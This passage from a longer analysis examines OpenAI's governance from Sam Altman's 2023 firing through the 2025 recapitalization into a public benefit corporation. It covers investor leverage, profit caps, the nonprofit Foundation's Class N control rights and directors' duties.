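*OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy) cites law professors who doubted the funds would succeed. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor", and thought the employees had more leverage. Paul Weitzel considered any such case weak and added that boards may dismiss even visionary founders, as Apple's did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s. A court would also have struggled to estimate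 the damage while OpenAI was still operating and the $86 billion sale might still go ahead. Altman's return on Tuesday night removed the reason to sue.

### Why the threat to resign was credible

On Monday, most of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the letter as quoted in 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*.

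Without that assurance, leaving would have been expensive. Under the agreement that governed their stakes, employees who left could lose everything that had not yet vested. An engineer with $2 million still to vest would have had to give it up, look for a new job and hope that colleagues did the same. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate included the cost of making up for such losses, so the engineer could expect to keep the money and continue working with the same colleagues and boss.

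The share sale gave the staff another reason to want Altman back. If employees had sold the whole $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.4 million each, though some would have had far more to sell than others. Many may also have signed out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. Murati testified that the board had followed no process "that could be trusted", and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

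Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, who were weighing how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. Luciano-Adams reports that she said it made the threat of mass resignation much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner may have preferred to blame Microsoft rather than admit that she and her colleagues had misjudged the staff, but Sutskever also testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

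Nadella gave a different account of his motives. He said that the employees were already planning to leave and that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He may have meant it, but offering them jobs elsewhere made it harder for the board to control them. He also had reason to play down Microsoft's influence, because the company was accused of helping to break a charitable trust.

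The CMA's finding lies between the two accounts. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives had organized the letter and done much of the persuading. Microsoft barely spoke to the directors during the crisis and dealt mainly with Altman.

### Could a few directors endanger the whole investment?

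On Monday evening, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and called for changes in how OpenAI was run. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, noted that Nadella left open whether Microsoft wanted directors of its own. To investors, the weekend's events suggested that a few people with no money in the company could put their entire investment at risk without warning.

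Much of what happened supports that reading. Four directors made the decision, and with Altman and Brockman off the board, the three outside directors could uphold it even after Sutskever changed his mind. Within a day, the share sale at an $86 billion valuation was in doubt, and by Monday most of the staff were threatening to leave.

During the crisis, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic and making Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Lopatto reports that Toner testified she considered this worth discussing among their difficult options. Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger under its approval rights, but it could not have blocked Amodei's appointment. The other investors could not have blocked either by themselves.

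The directors' lack of a financial stake only partly explains the firing. The three outside directors could not outvote the three insiders, so they needed Sutskever's vote. According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. As a founder and senior employee, Sutskever presumably had a great deal to lose if OpenAI collapsed. Altman, whom the investors most wanted to keep, had no direct equity stake in the company.

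OpenAI's investors had no director who could hear the accusations, ask for evidence or try to delay the decision. This distinguished the firing from one at an ordinary company, where a board can also dismiss a chief executive suddenly and staff may follow a popular one out. Nadella received no explanation beyond the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid". He testified that this "just didn't sort of suffice" for the chief executive of a company Microsoft had invested in, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city".

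Microsoft might not have changed the result even if it had used its earlier right to appoint a director. With a seventh member on the board, four votes would still have been a majority. The four directors had kept their plans from Altman and Brockman, who also sat on the board, and might well have kept them from a director who worked for Altman's largest backer.

The dismissal put the investment at risk because the staff might leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made it easier to go. It did not cancel anyone's claim, end Microsoft's license or stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT. A venture fund therefore had a second danger to consider besides the board, because the largest investor could bear to let the company fail and the fund could not.

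### Or had investors worried too much?

Others concluded instead that investors had prevailed. "Looks like the money won", wrote Fortune (2023), which expected fewer surprises for Nadella from then on. A group of civil society organizations told the CMA that Microsoft's job offers had "effectively forced the OpenAI board to back down" (Article 19, *CSOs Submission To CMA on MS OpenAI partnership*, 2024). The board had full legal control but could not keep Altman out for a week, so its power over profits might have seemed equally weak.

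The share sale supports this view. It was back on track as soon as Altman returned, at the same valuation of $86 billion, The Information reported. The buyers later agreed to that price, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion*, which relays a report by Bloomberg. Suppose that a buyer who had been willing to pay $86 billion before the crisis now saw a 10 percent chance of a second dismissal that would ruin the company. That buyer should have offered about

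0.90 × $86 billion = $77 billion.

The unchanged price suggests that Thrive's group thought the risk had gone, or that OpenAI's business had improved enough to make up for it. Perhaps the price was set before the crisis and nobody wanted to renegotiate. In any case, a badly frightened buyer could have withdrawn.

Pressure from investors alone did not make the board reverse course. Investors pressed it on Saturday and Sunday, and it responded by appointing Shear. It changed course only after most of the staff had threatened to leave for jobs that Microsoft was ready to pay for. Neither Toner's nor Sutskever's reported explanation for the reversal includes the talk of a lawsuit.

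The directors also never lost their legal power. Nobody outvoted them or obtained a court order against them, and they could have let the staff leave. By Toner's account, they gave in because they came to think that OpenAI's collapse would not serve the nonprofit's mission. Directors who believed that OpenAI's work was dangerous might have accepted a mass resignation because it would at least have slowed that work, so investors could not count on every future board to preserve the company.

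The outcome also depended on circumstances that might not recur. Nearly all the employees wanted the same thing, many were about to sell stock, and a company with a license to the technology was prepared to spend $25 billion on hiring them. A different dispute might have divided the staff. If the board had delayed a new model for safety reasons, for example, many researchers might have supported it, and few would have resigned to get a payout for a venture fund.

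Microsoft could reasonably have concluded that it had less to fear from the board than its contracts implied. A small fund had less reason to feel safe. Its own efforts had achieved little, and it had recovered its investment because Microsoft and the staff wanted the same outcome.

### New directors and a temporary observer

On Tuesday Altman texted Microsoft about candidates for the new board. The messages became public with the names removed, and Nadella's testimony in May 2026 led to a fuller version. GeekWire reports that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott had suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist and former Amazon director, until Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

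Microsoft had more success keeping people off the board than getting its own candidates onto it. The American Bazaar reported that the company suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom joined at first. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky" because he was unpredictable. Altman was prepared to accept Summers anyway and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

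Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof that a profit-making company had chosen a charity's directors. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore him. He said Microsoft could have done nothing if it had. Taylor, by then the nonprofit's chairman, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. That is legally correct, but the old board was negotiating under the threat of losing its staff, and Altman was checking the names with Microsoft, which had made that threat possible. The CMA knew of the consultation and concluded that Microsoft's role in it was not decisive.

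Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him, with Taylor as chairman. The old directors won two concessions in return. Altman came back without a board seat, and the new board was to investigate the events behind his dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new independent directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the November messages.

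After the crisis, investors had more familiar directors but no new power over them, and the nonprofit kept all its earlier powers. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly "general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the problem. Taylor and Summers had spent their careers in business and economic policy, and investors could expect them to give notice and explanations before a major decision.

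Microsoft obtained one new right in December 2023, to send an observer to the nonprofit's board. An observer normally attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote, so this addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises without giving Microsoft a say in decisions. It did not guarantee that Microsoft would be informed, since directors can usually ask an observer to leave the room, and the four who dismissed Altman had not told two of their fellow directors beforehand.

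Microsoft gave up its right to the seat in July 2024, after about seven months, while the CMA was investigating whether the events of November had given it control of OpenAI. The published decision does not explain why, but the seat was of modest use to Microsoft and awkward to hold while it was telling regulators that it did not control OpenAI. By January 2025 the nonprofit's board had grown to ten directors, of whom only Altman worked for OpenAI, and Microsoft had no right to appoint any of them.

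## What investors asked for in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's investors had a chance to change their contracts in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI sought several billion dollars in new funding. On August 30 the Financial Times, citing three people involved in the talks, reported that OpenAI was discussing a new corporate structure with investors. The three expected OpenAI to simplify its nonprofit structure to attract backers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Considers Changes to Its Corporate Structure* (2024). In a reply reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Considers Making Corporate Structure More Attractive to Investors*, OpenAI said the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not promise that it would stay in control.

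By mid-September 2024, the valuation at which the round's convertible notes would turn into shares depended on OpenAI adopting a new structure without the profit cap. If the restructuring failed, OpenAI would have to renegotiate the valuation, probably downward, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024). For example, a $150 million note would turn into 0.1 percent of the company at a $150 billion valuation, but 0.15 percent at $100 billion.

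Later that month, sources told Reuters that OpenAI planned to remove the business from the nonprofit's control, leave the nonprofit with a minority stake and give Altman equity for the first time (*OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*, 2024).

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI wrote publicly that it needed more capital than it had imagined. It said investors wanted to back it but at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning fewer terms made to order for one company. It proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. In *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, Hays (2024) inferred that OpenAI was trying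 to appease investors who "may have previously declined" because of the structure and the cap. Neither Hays nor OpenAI named anyone who had declined.

In a May 15, 2025 letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the existing structure did not offer employees or investors "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that many potential investors in recent rounds had "declined to invest as a result". They added that the investments OpenAI did secure depended on near-term changes to the structure.

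### The deadlines in the contracts

The October 2024 round raised $6.6 billion and gave OpenAI two years to restructure. Accounts differ on what would happen if it missed the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back. A source in ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* said that only some investors had this right, and that they could renegotiate instead. The Peak, citing a New York Times report based on documents, wrote that the investment would turn into debt. These accounts are compatible, because a convertible note that never converts is still a loan, which the company has to repay or renegotiate.

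SoftBank's agreement of March 31, 2025, had a shorter deadline and a clearer penalty. SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April. They would pay up to $30 billion more in December if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the second payment would fall to $10 billion, so half of the $40 billion depended on the restructuring.

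SoftBank Group said it had not yet paid the $20 billion at risk in its deal with OpenAI, so only the $6.6 billion from 2024 could have come due as a refund. Losing that future payment would have been easier for OpenAI to survive than having to return cash it had already spent on computing. Two writers nonetheless counted the $20 billion as money OpenAI might have to return. Garrison Lovely added it to the $6.6 billion and asked in Obsolete whether OpenAI might owe investors $26.6 billion plus interest, and Chan Loui wrote that OpenAI could have to return $20 billion.

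### Three objections

Press reports and OpenAI's own statements tend not to separate complaints about the limit on returns, the nonprofit's control, and the complexity of the whole arrangement. A company could fix any one of these without fixing the others, and the evidence for the three complaints varies in quality.

**The limit on returns** is the only one of the three objections that an investor has been quoted raising explicitly, in an anonymous remark to the Financial Times about being "capped on our upside". It is also the best documented in the deals. Removing the cap was one of the conditions that Reuters' sources described in September 2024, and SoftBank's published condition concerned the waterfall, the order of payment that included the caps.

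OpenAI seldom said that investors objected to the cap itself. In a May 2025 letter announcing that OpenAI would remove the cap, Altman gave a different reason. He wrote that the "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). Lovely objected that if there were many such companies, the caps should be irrelevant and nobody would need to remove them.

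Altman's argument gives the nonprofit a reason to accept a low price for its right to profits above the caps, because that right is worth less if competition makes enormous profits unlikely. But every dollar the nonprofit gave up would go to shareholders, so the change could be trivial for the nonprofit and valuable to investors only if the two sides disagreed about how likely those profits were.

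There is little evidence from investors themselves that they objected to the nonprofit's control. In September 2024 Reuters described the end of that control as "a move generally welcomed by its investors", but quoted none of them. Nadella had called for governance changes after Altman's firing, but he did not publicly ask OpenAI to remove the nonprofit. OpenAI itself made the objection most firmly. As late as April 2025 it was arguing that it had to end the nonprofit's controlling role to raise money, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

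OpenAI had a legal reason to make this argument, regardless of what investors had told it. Chan Loui explains that under the doctrine of cy pres, a charity can change its purpose only if the original one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI maintained that it was changing only its activities, not its purpose. If a court disagreed, OpenAI would have needed to show that its purpose had become impracticable, and its best evidence would have been investors' refusal to fund it under nonprofit control. Chan Loui also reports the critics' reply that the nonprofit exists to make AGI benefit humanity rather than to build it first, so it could continue with less money and at a slower pace.

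SoftBank had signed its agreement two weeks before that April report, and the condition it published did not mention control, though the contract may contain more than SoftBank's summary. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, wrote that the deal originally required OpenAI to become a "fully for-profit corporation". Since the company SoftBank was investing in already sought profits for its investors, that phrase could mean a company free of the nonprofit's control or merely one with ordinary shares.

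Nearly all the evidence that investors objected to the complexity of OpenAI's structure comes from OpenAI itself, which used the words "bespokeness" and "easy-to-understand." The people who told the Financial Times about a simpler structure could have been on either side of the talks.

The letter to Bonta needs careful reading because of its date and its recipient. OpenAI's lawyers wrote it ten days after the company had decided to keep the nonprofit in control, so they could hardly blame that control for driving investors away. They also had little reason to emphasize the cap, because Bonta's office protects charitable assets and removing the cap would take future profits from a charity. Making shares easier to understand sounds harmless by comparison. Lovely, who obtained the letter, reported in Obsolete that investors had declined because of OpenAI's "unusual governance structure", but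 the lawyers' sentence refers to the kind of equity on offer.

Capped claims were complex and hard to value, but OpenAI could have simplified the terms without abolishing the cap. It could have given every investor the same multiple and the same place in the order of payment, replacing pages of calculation with one number. Nobody appears to have proposed this, perhaps because existing holders would never have agreed on the number, or because a simpler cap was not what investors wanted.

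### The change of plan in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, wrote that the decision came after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including the removal of the caps. Altman said OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

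| | Terms in force | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| What investors own | A claim in an order of payment | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| The nonprofit | Controls the company and owns the residual | Owns shares without control | Controls the company and owns shares |
| Duty of those running the company | Mission before profit | Balance mission and shareholders | Balance mission and shareholders |

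Investors should have protested if they cared mainly about control, and been satisfied if they cared mainly about the cap or the complexity, since both were still due to be removed. The episode is therefore evidence about whether control was their main concern, but it doesn't show whether they objected more to the cap or to the complexity.

SoftBank was satisfied with the new plan. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told an earnings press conference on May 13 that "nothing has really changed" and that the plan was "something that we expected", NBC DFW reported. He also repeated that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year. Goto had some reason to sound calm, because SoftBank's shareholders were worried about its very large investment and a public quarrel would not have helped. But he still held firm on the deadline, which suggests that his satisfaction with the plan was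 sincere.

Microsoft was the biggest holdout among the investors, according to anonymous sources in Advisor Perspectives' *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025), and it wanted any new structure to protect the $13.75 billion it had invested. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft also wanted access to OpenAI's technology after 2030, when its existing rights would end. Neither demand required the nonprofit to give up control.

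OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an outline in September 2025, after months of what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called "painful negotiations". Under their nonbinding memorandum, the nonprofit would keep control and also receive equity, which OpenAI said would be worth more than $100 billion.

Altman told reporters in May that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need". According to Fortune (2025), he said that some investors liked the business but did not care about the mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money". Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers cited its failure to attract certain investors as a threat to the mission. Altman and the lawyers may have had different investors in mind. Still, within about a month OpenAI had gone from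 arguing that it could not raise money under nonprofit control to saying that it comfortably could, and the main change in that time was to its own plan.

What new investors did that summer is better evidence than any of these statements. Oreskovic had warned in May that OpenAI needed many more backers, who might be less accommodating than SoftBank. In August OpenAI raised another $8.3 billion at the $300 billion valuation set in March, when it was still planning to end nonprofit control. T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and TPG all invested for the first time despite nonprofit control, though they had no earlier commitment to defend. The unchanged valuation does not prove that they were indifferent to control, because OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $10 billion in June to $13 billion.

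### Reasons to doubt the test

In a discussion below his Obsolete article on the letter, Lovely instead called the investors' apparent satisfaction "the biggest tell" that the new plan differed little from the old one. On this view, investors did care about control, and OpenAI had kept nonprofit control in name while giving them much of what they wanted.

The last row of the table supports him. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the PBC's directors would by default have no duty to put the mission first. If the mission required a safety delay that would cost investors $10 billion, the LLC's managers had to order it, while a PBC's directors could decide the cost was too high. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's organizers, told Lovely that the new arrangement was "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC".

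The nonprofit would still have considerable power. OpenAI's letter promised it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, the right to remove them at any time for any reason, and a veto over a sale of the company or a change to its mission. Investors who feared another sudden firing therefore still faced that risk. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* noted that the events of November 2023 could in theory happen again, but called this extremely unlikely because Altman had much more influence over the new board. The nonprofit and the PBC would also have the same directors at first. Investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because they trusted the people exercising it, in which case they might stop accepting it if those people left.

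By May, the attorneys general were examining the plan, and either could have gone to court to stop it. For an investor who disliked nonprofit control, the alternative to a public benefit corporation that kept it was probably a long legal fight with the caps still in place. Taking the deal shows that an investor wanted the cap gone more than it wanted the nonprofit gone, but the investor may still have objected to the nonprofit.

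It seems fairly clear that investors objected more to the profit caps than to the nonprofit's control. SoftBank and Microsoft could both have delayed the restructuring or made it more expensive, but neither is reported to have used that power to get rid of the nonprofit. Both insisted on financial terms instead. On the day of the announcement, Lovely predicted that investors would accept the nonprofit's control in return for the end of the caps, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December on those terms.

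### Investors kept paying

The old terms may not have been much of an obstacle. Investors put about $25 billion into OpenAI from October 2024 to August 2025, while the caps were still in force: the $6.6 billion round, the first $10 billion of the SoftBank-led round, and the $8.3 billion in August. Reuters' sources had described strong demand in September 2024. The August tranche was five times oversubscribed, according to *OpenAI’s latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025). Some earlier backers complained that they had received too little of it because OpenAI had made room for new ones.

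Taken literally, "five times oversubscribed" means that investors placed about $41 billion in orders for an $8.3 billion offering. Actual demand was probably lower, since investors who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they want, though they would not do so if they were reluctant to buy.

OpenAI had also raised more than competitors that offered ordinary shares. Smith put Anthropic's total fundraising at $14.3 billion by August 2025 and xAI's at $10 billion, although OpenAI's letter to Bonta put xAI's at more than $12 billion. The letter argued that competition from companies such as xAI, Meta and Google made a new structure necessary. But xAI had raised less than OpenAI, and Meta and Google were spending money from their own businesses, which OpenAI could not match by changing its shares. The fundraising comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's argument,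 because OpenAI had more revenue than its young rivals and might have raised even more on normal terms.

A round can be oversubscribed even if many investors declined it. Suppose 30 funds consider a $6.6 billion offering, ten decline because of the terms, and the other 20 ask for $13 billion. The round is then about twice oversubscribed, and OpenAI can truthfully say that many investors turned it down. Lovely had written that the letter contradicted an earlier report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. When a reader pointed out that both could be true, he conceded that "contradicted is too strong a word", though he still thought the two claims were in tension.

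Apple is the only prominent company known to have dropped out. Reuters had expected it to invest in 2024, but it was not on the final list. No reason was given, and as a maker of phones and software, Apple may have had several unrelated to the caps.

OpenAI could also reply that past rounds were too small to settle the question. Its December 2024 statement described what investors needed "at this scale of capital", and Altman wrote in May 2025 that OpenAI currently needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Venture funds and a few technology companies can fill a round of $6.6 billion. To raise a hundred times as much, a company needs pension funds, insurers and eventually the stock market, where unusual terms put off more buyers. This forecast is plausible, but it concerns investors OpenAI had not yet approached, so it doesn't support the claim that the terms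 had already kept OpenAI from raising the money it needed.

The strongest answer to the sceptics is that investors in both large deals bought instruments designed to convert into securities with better terms. SoftBank acquired "convertible interest rights", which would become preferred shares in a new company once the recapitalization was complete. Those shares carried a 1x liquidation preference, so if OpenAI closed or was sold at a low price, SoftBank would get its original investment back before ordinary shareholders received anything. The August investors joined the same $40 billion round and presumably bought on similar terms.

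The invented odds used earlier for the cap show how much this matters. With those odds, an uncapped investment returned 2.6 times the money on average and one with a 10x cap returned 1.1 times. An investor who thought OpenAI had an 80 percent chance of removing the cap would expect

0.80 × 2.6 + 0.20 × 1.1 = 2.3 times the money.

Investors who might have refused OpenAI's capped terms could still find the investment attractive if they expected the company to restructure. Heavy demand in 2024 and 2025 therefore reflects confidence in a restructuring at least as much as tolerance for the old terms. If investors in the 2024 round could reclaim their money after two years, they took even less risk, provided that OpenAI had not spent it by then.

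SoftBank's fallback payment is harder to explain this way. SoftBank had committed to invest a second $10 billion in December even if OpenAI missed the deadline to recapitalize and its investors' returns were still capped. SoftBank might have hoped for a restructuring in 2026, and it had other reasons to keep OpenAI solvent, including their joint data center project, Stargate.

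## The 2025 recapitalization and the objections it met

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Investors and employees exchanged their capped claims for shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object if the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept certain powers over the company. The exchange removed the limit on returns but changed the nonprofit's control much less.

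### From capped claims to shares

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees, former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

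OpenAI describes everyone's shares as "the same type of traditional stock", which is a slight simplification. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (Donovan, 2025) reports that the company's certificate of incorporation authorizes 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. SoftBank's agreement had promised it preferred shares with a liquidation preference, so there is still a minor order of payment among shareholders, of a kind familiar to every venture fund.

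The exchange reduced Microsoft's share of the first $100 billion OpenAI paid out from about $53 billion under the 2023 terms to $27 billion, based on its 27 percent of the shares. The shares are worth more than the old claim only if OpenAI's owners receive over $341 billion in total, or $409 billion if the first annual increase in the caps had taken effect. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion, already more than its cap.

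The Foundation made the opposite trade, giving up the residual for a share of whatever OpenAI earns. The table compares the residual with that share, using the figure of $275 billion for all the capped claims from Musk's expert David Schizer. It adds 20 percent a year to that figure in cases where time passes, and leaves out inflation, dilution, the warrant described below and any claims sold after 2023.

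| What OpenAI's owners receive | Nonprofit, old terms | Foundation, 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion at once | about $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion at once | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion after 8 years | at most $26 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion after 5 years | $4.33 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $5 trillion after 15 years | $857 billion | $1.3 trillion |

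The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI disappoints or grows slowly. It does far worse if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable within a few years, the case the founders designed the cap for. In the fourth row, about $3 trillion goes to other shareholders instead of the Foundation. In the last row, the Foundation gets less under the old terms only because of the annual increase.

So whether 26 percent was a fair price depends on how likely one thinks a quick and enormous success is. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the state hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, but gives no figures. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reserved judgment because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the terms of the warrant. Many of the cap figures have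 since come out in the Musk trial.

The warrant entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The number of shares increases as the price rises above that level. This restores part of the residual, but outsiders can't tell how much because OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity". Not For Private Gain warns that the target could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution, although the old residual also rewarded early profits because its caps rose over time.

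### A contract that investors can mostly read

The exchange removed much of the complexity OpenAI had complained about, since a fund no longer has to forecast when OpenAI will pay off older claims. A fund can also now read the main rules, because a Delaware corporation has to file its certificate of incorporation with the state, whereas the LLC's operating agreement was private.

Investors also no longer hold their stakes under the agreement in which OpenAI told them to think of their money as a donation. OpenAI Group still doesn't have to pay dividends, but that matters less without a cap on returns.

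OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the powers of its safety committee, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee a right of approval over the company. An investor needs both documents to know how far the nonprofit can interfere.

### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of common stock called Class N, which is separate from its 26 percent stake. As long as it holds this stock, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. OpenAI set out these powers in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Under the same memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

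- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock that votes on directors (with an exception for some Class B shares);
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N.

The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

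Investors did gain one new power. According to Not For Private Gain, which read the certificate, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation objected, holders of 90 percent of the remaining shares would have had to agree to a removal at closing, so Microsoft could have blocked it alone. Even a successful vote would achieve little, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

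These rules would not have prevented the board from dismissing Altman in November 2023. If four of six directors dismissed him today, the shareholders could vote out two of them within a year, and the Foundation would name their replacements.

The Foundation has more direct power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

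The committee has used this authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Shareholders presumably lost some revenue each time, but none is known to have complained.

The two states also attached conditions that make the arrangement hard to undo. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for Class N or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. California also required a majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group, a public report on the mission at least once a year, and quarterly meetings with senior managers. Neither side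 can end the memorandum without the other's consent.

The parties to the old LLC contract could have amended it among themselves, but an investor who asked the Foundation to surrender its Class N shares as a condition of a new funding round would now have to wait while the attorney general decided whether to go to court.

### Directors' duties before and after

Under the LLC agreement, the mission came before profit in every decision. The new certificate of incorporation keeps a version of that rule for decisions about safety and security, in which directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In all other decisions they balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation do.

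| Decision | Old LLC | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model that may be dangerous | Mission first | Mission only |
| Selling a useful model at a loss so that more people can afford it | Mission first | Balance |
| Lobbying for or against a new law | Mission first | Balance |

The new rule on safety looks stricter than the old one. The LLC's managers could consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission. OpenAI Group's directors are barred from considering those interests at all in safety decisions, though they could still argue that the mission needs a solvent company. Investors also got less on safety than the May 2025 plan had seemed to offer. But in commercial decisions, shareholders' interests now count for their own sake.

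The boundary between safety decisions and other decisions is unclear. Suppose OpenAI finds that a profitable chatbot makes some teenagers dependent on it. If the directors treat this as a safety issue, they must ignore the lost revenue. If they treat it as product design, they can weigh the revenue against the harm. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", and calls on the company to publish the contract that would settle how the phrase is interpreted.

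The right to sue has also changed. The attorneys general once supervised the entire business because the charity managed all of it. They can still sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties or OpenAI breaks its agreements with the states, but they can no longer challenge most of the company's commercial decisions. Shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance the interests they must consider, but only if those suing together own at least 2 percent of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion worth of shares. For companies listed on a national exchange, Delaware sets the threshold at 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

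A stock market listing would therefore let much smaller investors sue on the grounds that the board had sacrificed their money to the mission. They would still be unlikely to win, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit mission, though such companies had existed for more than a decade.

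### The same people on both boards

By late 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and nine of them also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. When the Foundation's board decides whether to remove the company's directors, most of its members are deciding whether to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors becomes "effectively meaningless" if these shared members feel loyal mainly to the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

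OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The old structure had only one board, and only the attorneys general oversaw it, but its members owed their duty to the mission alone. Nine people now serve as directors of both the charity and a company with shareholders, and they owe a different duty in each role. California requires them to attend annual training on the difference.

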